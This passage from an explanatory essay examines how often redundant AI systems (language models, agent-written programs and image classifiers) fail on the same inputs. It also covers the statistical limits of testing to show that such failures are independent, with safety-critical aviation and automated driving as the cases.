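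Suppose two models each miss 30 percent of the questions. If they failed independently, both would be wrong on about 18 percent of the questions that at least one of them misses. If other models' wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, the expected rate of shared wrong answers is 0.18 · 0.6, or about 11 percent. A higher rate suggests that the two models have something in common beyond the tempting options. It could also mean that some questions are harder than others, which the 18 percent figure ignores because it uses only each model's overall failure rate.

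Models can also favour answers in a particular position, such as the first option listed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves the model's preferences but breaks any link to a particular question. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. On six of the questions, all four models tested were wrong. The overlap was not statistically significant, because the comparison used only 12 questions.

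It is still unclear whether more capable models fail in more similar ways. The HELM results suggest that they do, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* found the opposite for computer programs, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. The kind of task may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and some of the questions that the best models still miss may have a wrong answer key. Good models would then all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. For the programming tasks, the researchers checked the expected results against solutions written by people.

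### Programs written by AI

Cheap AI programming has made it practical to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* gave their specification to 23 language models running in five agent systems, which let a model write, run and correct code. Each model wrote one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

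At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The researchers could calculate a correlation for 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points lie almost in a line. The published vote counts imply that 18 programs shared the same 419 failures. A smaller set of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

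Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 times for a single program. The paper calls this strong evidence that the method is useful, but the average exaggerates the benefit because most of the gain comes from outvoting one very bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others together, and without it the single-program average is 173. Voting could not correct the mistake about circles in any group where two members made it. About 68 percent of the groups never failed, but a developer who had run the same million tests could also have picked one of the 27 programs without failures.

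The other study covered many more tasks, with 12 models, 224 problems from programming contests, five languages and three styles of instruction. Each program first had to pass three basic tests. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. The next table gives redundancy effectiveness, which is the gain from voting as a share of the gain possible if the programs failed independently.

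| Members of the group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped somewhat, and rewording the instructions hardly helped. A careful choice of models can recover more than half of the ideal gain. Pairing GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered 0.59 of it with three versions and 0.69 with five. But even the most reliable pair of models had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone.

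The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying fault. They used totals such as the grid's size to judge whether values on the grid were connected, without looking at the layout. Programs with the same fault can fail on different tests in a small test set and still fail together on other tests.

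### Where shared failures come from

Two networks may both be marked wrong on the same picture because it is blurred, its label is wrong, their training data lacked pictures of that kind, or their architecture cannot use the relevant evidence. Each cause needs a different remedy. Training the networks on separate data won't help them read a sign covered in mud, and a wrong label in the test set is not a failure of the networks.

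Gottschalk and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from the other causes of the overlap. They sorted the test pictures into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, and measured the correlation within each group. If difficulty explained all the overlap and uncertainty measured difficulty well, the correlation would have been near zero. In the most uncertain group it was still 0.23 to 0.45, depending on the training and the data set. In the most certain group it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too.

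Wrong or ambiguous labels could explain the result for the certain group, such as a handwritten "l" that looks exactly like an "i". So could a mistake that both networks learned thoroughly from similar data. The numbers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but a person could look at the pictures.

A more direct method follows from Eckhardt and Lee's model. A developer trains many networks of each kind, varying the data source and the architecture separately, and counts how many of each kind misclassify a given picture. People then check the picture's label without seeing the networks' answers.

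| Networks that misread the picture | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Most of every kind, and people dispute the label | wrong or ambiguous label |
| Most of every kind, and people agree on the label | hard picture, or a gap in every data collection |
| Mostly those trained on one collection | fault or gap in that collection |
| Mostly those with one architecture | limits of that architecture |

The collections must come from different sources, because random halves of one collection share its gaps and labelling habits. The correlation of 0.57 to 0.66 that remained with separate halves of EMNIST and CIFAR-10 could therefore come from difficult inputs, the common source or both. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' results suggest that the source matters, since models trained on other collections shared fewer errors with ResNet-50 at similar accuracy. For the AI-written programs, inspection of the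 code suggests that difficult geometry and an ambiguous specification contributed to shared failures. Overlapping training text may also have taught many models the same wrong shortcut, but the experiment did not vary that text.

### Overlap on unfamiliar inputs

A test on ordinary pictures can greatly underestimate how much two networks' failures overlap on the road. Suppose that each network fails on 1 percent of clear pictures and 40 percent of pictures taken in fog, and that their failures are independent within each condition. In a test without fog, the second network fails on 1 percent of the pictures that the first fails on. If 2 percent of the pictures on the road show fog, that share rises to 19 percent for the same two networks.

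The 2026 study of contest problems tested programs separately on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The score for shared failures, which would be 0 if failures were independent, rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases. The share of pairs with a statistically significant excess of joint failures rose from 66 to 72 percent.

The rise in the score overstates the change in how much failures overlap. By definition, the score equals the correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it grows with more tests even if the correlation stays the same. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, so the two scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77. Failures seem to overlap only moderately more on edge cases.

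For image classifiers the evidence is less direct. Fort and colleagues tested separately trained networks on pictures that fit none of the networks' categories, so the experiment could not measure how often one network would correct another. Mania and colleagues and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured how much networks' errors overlap on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

### What testing can establish

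Two versions may still fail together in use even if a developer finds no joint failures in testing. If the true probability of a joint failure is p, then n independent tests produce no joint failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence. After testing 10,000 pictures without a joint failure, a developer can therefore conclude only that the joint failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

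Finding no joint failures in 10,000 pictures is weak evidence that the two versions fail independently. If each version failed on 10 of the pictures, assuming independence and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million, 300 times lower than the limit that the test supports without that assumption. If the versions instead shared a tenth of their failures, the joint failure rate would be one in 10,000, and a test of this size would still find no joint failures more than a third of the time.

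Testing is not a practical way to confirm the reliability required of the most critical systems. US civil aviation authorities require critical systems to fail at most about once in a billion hours. Showing this directly would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at this level of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for designers to take it for granted.

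Gottschalk and colleagues made the same calculation for automated driving. German roads had about four deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres. Their most favourable estimate of the test data needed goes as follows:

1. One picture every 10 metres makes 25 billion pictures per death.
2. The 3/n rule raises this to 75 billion.
3. People may expect an automated car to be ten times safer than a human driver, which makes 750 billion.
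4. Half of the acceptable risk may come from causes other than misread pictures, which makes 1.5 trillion.

Labelling that many pictures would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's yearly economic output. Several of the factors are rough assumptions, and the least favourable estimate is 15,000 times higher.

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. If the car fails only when two independent networks both fail, each network can fail at a rate of √p and the pair will fail at a rate of p. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that the whole test would then need 52 million pictures, or 1.5 million with three networks.

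The saving almost disappears if the networks are even slightly dependent. For two networks with the same low failure rate p and a correlation of ρ, the joint failure rate is approximately

ρp + p².

If p is one in 100,000 and ρ is 0.01, the first term is one in 10 million and the second is one in 10 billion. The pair is only about 100 times more reliable than a single network, instead of the 100,000 times that independent failures would give. The test would again need at least 15 billion pictures, or about 37 billion if each network has its own test set. The lowest correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues obtained without badly damaging the networks was more than 20 times higher than 0.01. They estimate that correlations like those they measured would reduce the data required by at most a factor of ten.

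A developer also cannot save data by first proving that the correlation is low. A test with n pictures measures the correlation to within about 1/√n. To benefit fully from redundancy, the developer must show that the correlation is no larger than √p, where p is the failure rate allowed for the pair. This takes about 1/p pictures, roughly as many as testing the pair directly.

A developer can test smaller claims without assuming that the networks fail independently. Suppose the developer collects 30 pictures that the first network misclassifies, and the second classifies all of them correctly. By the 3/n rule, the second network probably fails on fewer than a tenth of the pictures that the first gets wrong. If the first network fails on 1 percent of pictures, this test needs about 3,000 labelled pictures. Given the overlaps measured so far, most pairs of image classifiers would not pass. The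 result holds only for the kinds of pictures tested, so the developer has to repeat the test for snow, fog and darkness.
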